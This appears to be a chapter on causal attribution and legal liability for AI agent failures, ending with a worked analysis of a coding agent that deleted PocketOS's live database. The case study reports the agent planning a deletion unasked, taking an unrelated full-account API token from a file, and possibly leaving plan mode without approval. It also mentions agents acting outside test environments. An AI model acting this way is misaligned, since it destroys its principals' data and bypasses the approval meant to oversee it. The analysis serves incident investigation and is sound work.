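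## Using an attribution in an audit or a liability claim

An engineer can use an attribution to find the failing step and repair the agent. Auditors, insurers and courts may want to use it when deciding whether a company should have prevented the harm and whether it has to pay. Causation is only part of that decision. In a negligence claim, the claimant usually has to show that the company owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused harm of a kind it could have foreseen.

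### What each result can support

Lawyers use the term "cause in fact" when they ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. A but-for finding is direct evidence of cause in fact, but it does not show fault. For example, if the right-hand corridor was clear, going left made the parcel late, but nobody was careless, because neither corridor looked better beforehand.

Importance scores are evidence about whether an operator took adequate precautions. The operator can calculate them before anything goes wrong, so a high score in a state it never tested may help a claimant show that the testing was inadequate. The Q-value gap of 0.72 for charging is a good reason to install an alarm for uncharged robots, but it is not evidence that the battery made any particular parcel late.

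| Result | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| But-for finding for one decision | The decision was a cause in fact | Whether anyone was at fault |
| But-for finding for a set of decisions | The decisions together were a cause in fact | How much each one counted |
| Shapley shares | A proposal for dividing compensation | Whether correcting one decision would have been enough |
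| Importance score | Where the operator needed tests and safeguards | What caused this outcome |
| Judge's reading of the log | Which steps to test first | Whether correcting the step would have helped |
| Replay with a control | How often runs like this one succeed after the change | What would have happened in this run |

Probabilities can also help with the standard of care. US judges sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 rule that omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. If obstacles arise independently in each corridor, a charged robot that can see both corridors in advance is late with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1. Cameras are worth installing if they cost less per trip than 0.09 times the loss from a late parcel. An operator could therefore be at fault for omitting the cameras even though the robot made no mistake.

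In a negligence claim, the claimant has to connect the harm to the company's carelessness, so the alternative to test is what a careful company would have done. In the case of the support agent that wrongly paid a refund, requiring a supervisor's approval would have stopped the refund with probability 0.9, while only making the agent reread the order history would have stopped it with probability 0.4. In civil cases, English and US courts usually ask whether careful conduct would more likely than not have prevented the loss. The claimant would meet that test if the standard of care required a supervisor's approval, but not if it required only rereading.

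A claimant can sometimes meet the same test without an agreed causal model. For the first of Haugh and Singal's two breast cancer patients, the probability that regular scans would have saved her was well above a half under every compatible model. For the second, the probability varied widely between models. An expert witness who gave the court a single Gumbel-max probability for the second patient would be hiding an assumption that might decide the case.

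An agent's decisions can cause a harm even when no single decision is a but-for cause. On the day when a weak battery and an obstacle would each have delayed the robot, neither skipping the charge nor going left passes the but-for test alone. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test perhaps the closest legal counterpart to the structural definitions. Under that test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, so skipping the charge and going left each count as a cause. An auditor should report the pair and leave the choice of legal test to the court.

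### Blame and what someone should have known

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a doctor whose patient has high blood pressure and dies from a drug's side effects. The doctor did not know that the drug was dangerous for such patients. The treatment's degree of responsibility for the death is 1, but its degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed. A lawyer might argue that the side effects are well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to what the doctor would then have known.

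An analyst can calculate blame from what someone believed before acting, what they should have believed, or what they believe after the event. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each as relevant.

The choice has a large effect on the courier robot's operator. Suppose that the building manager emailed on the morning of the delivery to say that the left corridor was closed, and the operator did not read the email. The robot charged and went left. If obstacles arise independently, the operator's degree of blame for the choice of corridor is:

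| Beliefs used | Chance that the left corridor is blocked | Chance that the right corridor is clear | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator believed that morning | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| What the email would have told the operator | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| What the operator believes after the delay | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without the email, the operator could not have known about the closure, and the middle figure would fall to 0.09 while the last stayed at 0.9. An auditor starts from the incident and so has the beliefs in the last row, but judging care by those beliefs would make an unlucky operator look as careless as one who ignored a warning.

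An attribution based on the right beliefs still does not settle moral or legal fault. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the other actions the person could have taken, and say that both seem necessary for moral questions.

They also suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults. An auditor can do this with runs that went well. Suppose two independent checks each block a wrongful refund. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the safe result, because the refund would have gone out only if both had failed. If there is only one check, its degree is 1. A degree of 1 in a successful run therefore shows where a single failure would have caused harm.

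### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and safety components of some regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically while they operate. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

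These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, gives these dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
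| Logs for the high-risk uses that the Act lists | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed, so it is unclear whether any provider has to file a report before December 2027. Systems already on the market when the logging duties start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

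The support agent would probably not count as high-risk, since paying refunds is not among the listed uses. The courier robot is a machine, and the July regulation took machinery out of the Act's direct requirements. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI, including logs and incident reports, to the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For many agents, an investigator will still depend on the records that a company chose to keep.

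A log can also satisfy the Act but contain too little information for a causal test. Article 12 requires logging of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but not of the saved states and random seeds that a faithful replay needs.

Causation is the trigger for incident reports. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limit is 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident. A serious incident, in the definition that Springlex also gives, is one in which the system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

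- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The link is between the harm and the whole system, so a provider does not have to identify the failing step before reporting. Under the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on the duty, an indirect link is sufficient, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A wrong medical analysis by an AI system would count even if it caused harm only through a clinician's later decision. An analyst may be able to divide the effect between the AI and the clinician, as in the simulated sepsis case. That division might matter for compensation, but a provider could not use it to avoid reporting.

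Early, rough evidence can meet the "reasonable likelihood" standard. A judge's reading of the log and a few replays may be enough to justify a first report, which can be incomplete, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Under Article 73, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who wants to test corrections should therefore save the original agent and its environment first, and work on a copy.

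### Product liability in the EU

A claimant who seeks compensation for a defective product in the EU does not have to prove fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software as a product. LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) notes that the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, which would have dealt with claims based on fault.

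The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Most attribution methods test a different causal claim. They replace one decision, whereas the claimant has to compare the product with one that lacks the defect.

The Directive does not cover a late parcel as damage in itself, but suppose the parcel held medicine, the delay injured a patient, and a court finds the robot defective because it could not see whether a corridor was blocked before entering. The alternative is then a robot that can see both corridors, which would have delivered the medicine on time if the right-hand corridor was clear. The probability that it was clear can again be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how obstacles arise. The manufacturer could still be liable for the missing camera even though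 the robot's left turn was reasonable.

Claimants seldom know how a manufacturer's product works, so the Directive lets them ask a court to order disclosure of evidence in the manufacturer's possession. It also requires courts to presume some facts, although the manufacturer can try to rebut them. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog, and an article on Mondaq describe the main presumptions:

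| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer refused to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety requirements | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
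| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The presumption about typical damage lets a claimant use a general pattern as evidence in a single case. For example, if robots without cameras are late ten times as often as robots with them, a court might accept that delays are typical of the defect. The manufacturer could answer with evidence about the particular run, such as a record that cleaners had closed both corridors that morning. A general pattern is easier to establish than a counterfactual, so the presumption shifts the harder work to the manufacturer, which is more likely to have the logs.

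The presumption for complex cases still requires the claimant to show that a causal link is likely. A counterfactual range from 0 to 1 may help show that proof is excessively difficult, but it does not show that the defect probably caused the damage. The claimant would also need evidence about the mechanism, such as a caretaker's testimony that obstacles in the two corridors are unrelated.

If a manufacturer refuses to disclose logs, the product is presumed defective, but the claimant still has to establish causation. The outcome is less clear if the manufacturer no longer has any logs to disclose. This could be common, because claimants can generally sue for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, while the AI Act only requires logs to be kept for six months.

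### The position of US regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. At an event on 25 September 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies are responsible for what their agents do, and objected to describing agents as if they were people. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, calls this the clearest message yet from an administration official on liability for autonomous agents. Ferguson wants to use existing law before considering new statutes. Within days, news reports said that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, partly over incidents in which agents acted outside their test environments.

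Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of control, the audit trails later showed it doing what someone had told it to do. Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs would help, but they would show only that an instruction came before an action. To find out whether the instruction caused the action, an investigator would have to rerun the agent with the instruction changed or removed.

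Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that no rule, statute or court decision supports these remarks so far. Ferguson's record also suggests a limited kind of liability. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that a provider is not liable merely because others could misuse a product that also has lawful uses. Nair (August 2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, counted at least 13 cases in the FTC's campaign against deceptive AI businesses, all of them about marketing claims.

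Criminal law is harder to apply. The main US hacking statute covers people who "intentionally access" a computer without permission. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents for this reason. A but-for finding could show that an agent's decision led to an intrusion, but not that any person intended one.

British regulators have taken a similar view of existing law. In the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications set out how current rules apply to personal AI agents. But Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability under existing law, especially for the developers of AI models.

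### The people who gave the agent access

Attribution along a trajectory begins with the agent's first step and ends with the outcome. Critics can fairly object that this directs attention to the agent and away from the people who gave it the power to cause harm. Those people chose the model, connected it to tools, issued its credentials and decided whether it had to ask for approval. Brinsa makes the same objection to news stories about agents "going rogue", such as the agent that deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS.

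In Brinsa's example, an employee asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The employee's company, the deployer, has given the agent access to customer records and outgoing email. The application's developer has set the agent to send messages without confirmation. The agent sends an email that discloses private information. An analyst who reads only the log of the run would blame the step where the agent put private details into the email.

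An analyst can include design and permission choices as variables in the same causal model as the agent's decisions. An analyst who omits them cannot find that they were causes. As Halpern notes, a model with no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused someone's lung cancer.

Suppose that anyone asked to confirm the email would have noticed the private details. The disclosure then required the agent's wording, both kinds of access and the missing confirmation. Each passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley shares, compared with a safe choice in each case, depend on which variables the analyst includes:

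| Variables in the model | Agent's share | Deployer's share | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's wording only | 1 | None | None |
| Wording, access and confirmation | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Wording, access to records, access to email and confirmation | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Adding people's choices to the model therefore answers the objection about causes, but it does not give a neutral way to divide compensation. The deployer's share rises from a third to a half merely because the analyst counts its access decisions separately, so lawyers for the deployer and the developer would each have reason to argue for a different list of variables. Halpern considers it an advantage of the structural approach that people must argue about which model better describes the world, as they already do in court.

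Many attribution tools also make it hard to add such variables. On Who&When, for example, a judge has to name one agent and one step, so it cannot answer that the company should never have given the agent a credential. To test a permission, the engineer has to remove it and rerun the agent from the beginning rather than from the failing step, because the agent's behavior may change as early as the first step, and it may find another route to the same harm.

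Tracing the outcome back to people's choices creates another problem, because many of those choices are but-for causes. The disclosure would not have happened if the company had never bought the agent or hired the employee. Considering duty and foreseeability narrows the list. Brinsa would have an investigator find out which party set up the dangerous situation, whether anyone could reasonably have stopped the harm, and what the parties knew and told customers. To answer these questions, an investigator needs contracts, access records and the minutes of the meeting where someone approved the agent, as well as the trajectory.

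### What an audit finding should state

"The agent's decision at step 12 caused the loss" is not a finding that anyone can check. The auditor should give the outcome, the alternative, the causal model, the definition of a cause, the range across compatible models, the number of re-runs and anything relevant that nobody recorded. For the late parcel, without a camera in the right corridor, a complete finding would be:

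| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The parcel was late |
| Alternative | Going right instead of left, with later decisions free to react |
| Causal model | The robot's equations, with separate noise for each corridor and no variable for installing cameras |
| Definition | But-for cause, among the robot's own decisions |
| Result | Going left was a cause with probability 0.9; charging and waiting were not causes |
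| Range across models | 0 to 1 for going left |
| Re-runs | None; the result comes from the equations |
| Not recorded | Whether the right corridor was clear |

The auditor should report the result together with the range, because a reader who sees only the 0.9 may think that the robot's choice probably caused the delay, when that figure depends on an untested assumption about how obstacles arise. If the choice of alternative is open to dispute, as it was for the wrongful refund, the auditor should report the result for each alternative.

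A finding based on replay should include the results of the control. In the back-office run that failed because of a faulty email, several corrections each led to success in all five continuations, while the original email, the control, did so in one of five. The 95 per cent intervals for these success rates, 57 to 100 per cent and 4 to 62 per cent, overlap slightly. The auditor should also report how many corrections were tried, because the best result out of nine will look good partly by luck.

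The list of missing records also shows where to look for more evidence. A cleaner's timetable or a caretaker's memory that the right corridor was open that day could narrow the range for the late parcel more than any further calculation.

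## A worked incident: the deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway hosted the volume. PocketOS and Railway both published accounts within days, so an analyst can try the whole procedure on a real loss. The verdicts below analyze reported facts and are not findings of fault.

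### The sequence of events

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted on X on 25 April. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before they go live. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It then looked for an API token, a secret string that authorises requests to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single deletion request, which Railway carried out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

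Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them, because the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Railway had recovered the data by Sunday. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Crane and Cooper agree the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

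In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the request and the use of the token, and adds that the API deleted volumes immediately, whereas Railway's web dashboard kept them for 48 hours in case the customer had made a mistake. Railway (2025) had introduced that delay the previous August. The API's documentation did warn that deletion was permanent. A Railway employee pointed this out in the help thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April.

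The accounts differ on several points. Crane and the AI Incident Database date the deletion to Friday 24 April, while Leib's wording implies Saturday. Crane says customers cannot limit a Railway token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and says this token covered the whole account because the process for creating it did not make the choice obvious. Crane believed the backups had been deleted along with the volume. Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable, and that Railway kept further copies elsewhere.

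Crane's statements about the agent are hard to reconcile. In the first post, Crane wrote that it acted "entirely on its own initiative". Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quote a later post in which Crane wrote that it "wasn't autonomous" and was in plan mode. In that mode, Cursor's agent should not change anything until the user approves. Cursor could clear this up, but Leib's report includes no reply from Cursor or Anthropic, although ABC News asked both for comment.

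### The outcome and the decisions

The tests below use as the outcome that PocketOS's customers did not have their recent bookings on Saturday morning, because this is what harmed them. If the outcome were the deletion request, nothing anyone did about backups could be a cause of it. Permanent loss of the data can't be the outcome because Railway recovered the data.

On Crane's account, the agent made three decisions that matter:

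1. It planned to delete a volume instead of asking the user about the mismatch.
2. It took a token from a file that had nothing to do with its task.
3. It sent the request without checking what the volume held.

The evidence for the last of these is an explanation the agent wrote when Crane asked why it had deleted the data. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are weak evidence, and several Hacker News commenters objected when Crane called this one a confession. A log of the session would show whether the agent looked anything up, but not what it assumed.

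People at PocketOS and Railway had made other decisions beforehand. PocketOS kept the token where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of the database that it could restore on its own. Railway issued a token that covered the whole account, let the API delete volumes immediately, and set up backups so that deleting a volume made its backups unavailable too.

It is less clear who decided that the agent could run the command without a person's approval. A reply in *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum about a different deletion, says that the agent runs a destructive command without confirmation if the user has turned on Auto-Run or put that command on an approved list. Crane does not say how PocketOS had set these options.

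### The but-for test on each decision

The table shows what would have happened if one decision at a time had been changed and the agent had reacted to the change. A decision passes if changing it would have made the bookings available on Saturday.

| Decision | Assumed alternative | Verdict on the reported facts | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plans to delete a volume | It asks the user | Passes | The user would have said no |
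| Agent takes the token | It uses only the credentials for its task | Probably passes | Those credentials could not delete the volume |
| Agent sends the request unchecked | It looks up what uses the volume | Unclear | The lookup would have mentioned production, and the agent would have stopped |
| PocketOS leaves the token readable | It keeps the token off the machine | Probably passes | The agent would not have found another way |
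| PocketOS has no recent copy | It makes a daily copy with another provider | Passes, except for the last day's bookings | The copy would have worked |
| Railway's token covers the whole account | The token covers one environment | Unclear | Which environment, and whether staging and production shared the volume |
| The same | The token can only manage domains | Probably passes | The agent would not have found another way |
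| Railway's API deletes at once | It waits 48 hours, like the dashboard | Passes | PocketOS would have undone the deletion on Friday |
| Railway's backups become unavailable | They stay available | Passes if they were recent | How old they were |
| Nobody has to approve the command | A person approves each deletion | Probably passes | The person would have read the request and understood it |

Several decisions count as causes, because the harm needed all of them. The token's scope is a less certain cause than it looks, because the narrower tokens that Railway offered might not have prevented the deletion. If PocketOS needed the token to manage the domains of its live service, limiting it to the production environment would still have left the production volume exposed. A token limited to staging might not have helped either if staging and production shared the volume, as some Hacker News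 commenters infer from the agent's explanation, though neither company has said so. The request would have failed with a token that could only manage domains, but none of the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list is limited in that way.

Whether the missing confirmation step caused the deletion also depends on what kind of step would have been there instead. Crane wants one that an agent cannot complete, such as approval by text message. Several commenters argue that if the API had merely required a second request, the agent would have sent it. Another commenter describes interfaces that first return a list of everything the request would delete. If the agent thought it was deleting staging data, a list that included the production database might have stopped it.

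Railway also did not start the recovery on Friday afternoon, and this omission passes the test even though it came after the deletion. The recovery took only 30 minutes, so the bookings would have been back by Saturday if Railway had started then. It is not clear why it didn't. Crane's first post quotes a reply from Cooper and later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, but Crane's Sunday post says Cooper acted "the moment he found out".

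### If the agent would have tried another route

Suppose the machine held a second token with the same powers, and the agent would have found it if the first had been missing. Removing only the first token would not have prevented the deletion, so leaving it there fails the but-for test by itself. Under that test, the cause is leaving both tokens there. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, leaving the first token there is still a cause by itself, because the analyst can hold fixed the fact that the agent never used the second.

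The but-for answer is more useful to PocketOS, which needs to know whether removing one file would have prevented the deletion. The second answer is closer to what most people mean when they ask what happened that Friday. Neither company has said whether there was a second token.

The effect of changing Railway's deletion process depends less on the agent's persistence. If every deletion route had a 48-hour delay, the agent's choice of token would not matter unless it also found a way to cancel the delay.

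### How the shares change

For the sake of the calculation, assume that every decision in the model was necessary for the harm and that the token's alternative is one that can only manage domains. Each decision then has a degree of responsibility of 1, however many others the analyst includes. The Shapley shares, compared with the safe alternatives, do change:

| Decisions in the model | Agent | PocketOS | Railway | Cursor |
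|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's three decisions | 1 | None | None | None |
| Also the readable token, the immediate deletion and the missing approval | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Also PocketOS's lack of a recent copy, the token's scope and the unavailable backups | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

The table counts the missing approval as Cursor's decision. If PocketOS had turned on Auto-Run, Cursor's ninth in the bottom row would move to PocketOS, and the agent, PocketOS and Railway would have a third each. Whether Cursor has any share therefore depends on a setting that nobody has reported, and the shares are not percentages of blame.

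The possibility of another route also changes the shares. If, in the middle row, the agent would have found another token half the time without this one, the harm requires all six decisions half the time and only the other five the rest of the time. The decision to leave the token readable then gets half of 1/6, or 0.083. Each of the other five decisions gets half of 1/6 plus half of 1/5, or 0.183, which raises the agent's total from 0.5 to 0.55. PocketOS's share halves only because the agent was persistent. An analyst can avoid this by defining PocketOS's decision as leaving any usable token on the machine.

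### What a score or a log reader would pick out

Nobody has published Q-values or action probabilities for this agent, so we can only guess how importance scores would rank its steps. The Q-value gap would probably be very large at the deletion request, but it would also be large at every earlier step where the agent could run commands and read the token, because it could have destroyed the live database at any of them. Those large gaps would have been a good reason to take the token away before the incident, but they would not help anyone decide afterwards which steps caused the deletion.

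If the agent usually asks for help when it hits a credential mismatch, outcomes would more likely vary most when it chooses again at that step than when it chooses again at the deletion request. By the time of the request, it had already planned the deletion and found a token, so it would probably have made the same choice.

Someone reading the log would probably blame the request, because it did the damage and went against the agent's instructions. Under the usual definition, the decisive error was the earlier plan to delete a volume, because that was the first mistake whose correction would have saved the data. Hacker News commenters, who had Crane's post but no log, disagreed more widely. Some blamed PocketOS for giving an agent access to production, some blamed Railway's tokens, and one called the incident "a disaster recovery issue at its root".

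### Which conclusions need a replay

The best-supported conclusion is that the lack of a delay in Railway's API was very probably a but-for cause of Saturday's disruption, whatever the agent was thinking. Crane and Railway agree that the API carried out the request at once, and Railway says the same deletion through the dashboard would have been reversible for 48 hours. Crane noticed the loss within minutes. Railway has since added the delay to the API, and its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) says it did so after seeing an agent make this kind of deletion. This fix is better evidence about causation than about fault, because it shows that a delay was possible but doesn't show that a careful company would already have added one. Tom's Hardware, however, reads Railway's account as appearing to admit some culpability.

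The public accounts also support the conclusion that a recent independent copy of the database would have prevented most of the disruption. They don't show what the agent would have done without the token, after a warning, or with a stricter plan mode. To find out, an engineer would have to replay the run from its original state, with the same files, prompts, project rules, Cursor settings and model version, using an imitation of Railway's API that records deletion requests without carrying them out.

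Cursor may have some of the necessary records. In *I can't believe this bug is back again*, a forum thread about an agent that left plan mode without permission, Cursor's support staff say engineers can use a request's ID to retrieve the prompts and the tools the agent ran, in order. Cursor keeps no such trace if the user had Privacy Mode on. The staff also say they are tracking several similar reports. If Crane's later post is right about plan mode, a failure of that mode is another possible cause, and the trace might show it.

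The engineer could restart the agent at the credential mismatch, with the original set-up as a control and then with each change. This could take many runs if the deletion was a rare choice. If the agent plans a deletion in one run out of 100, there is only an 18 per cent chance that 20 control runs will include one. Testing the token and the confirmation step would take fewer runs if the engineer restarted the agent just after it had planned the deletion. Finding out how often it makes such a plan would still take hundreds of runs from the mismatch.
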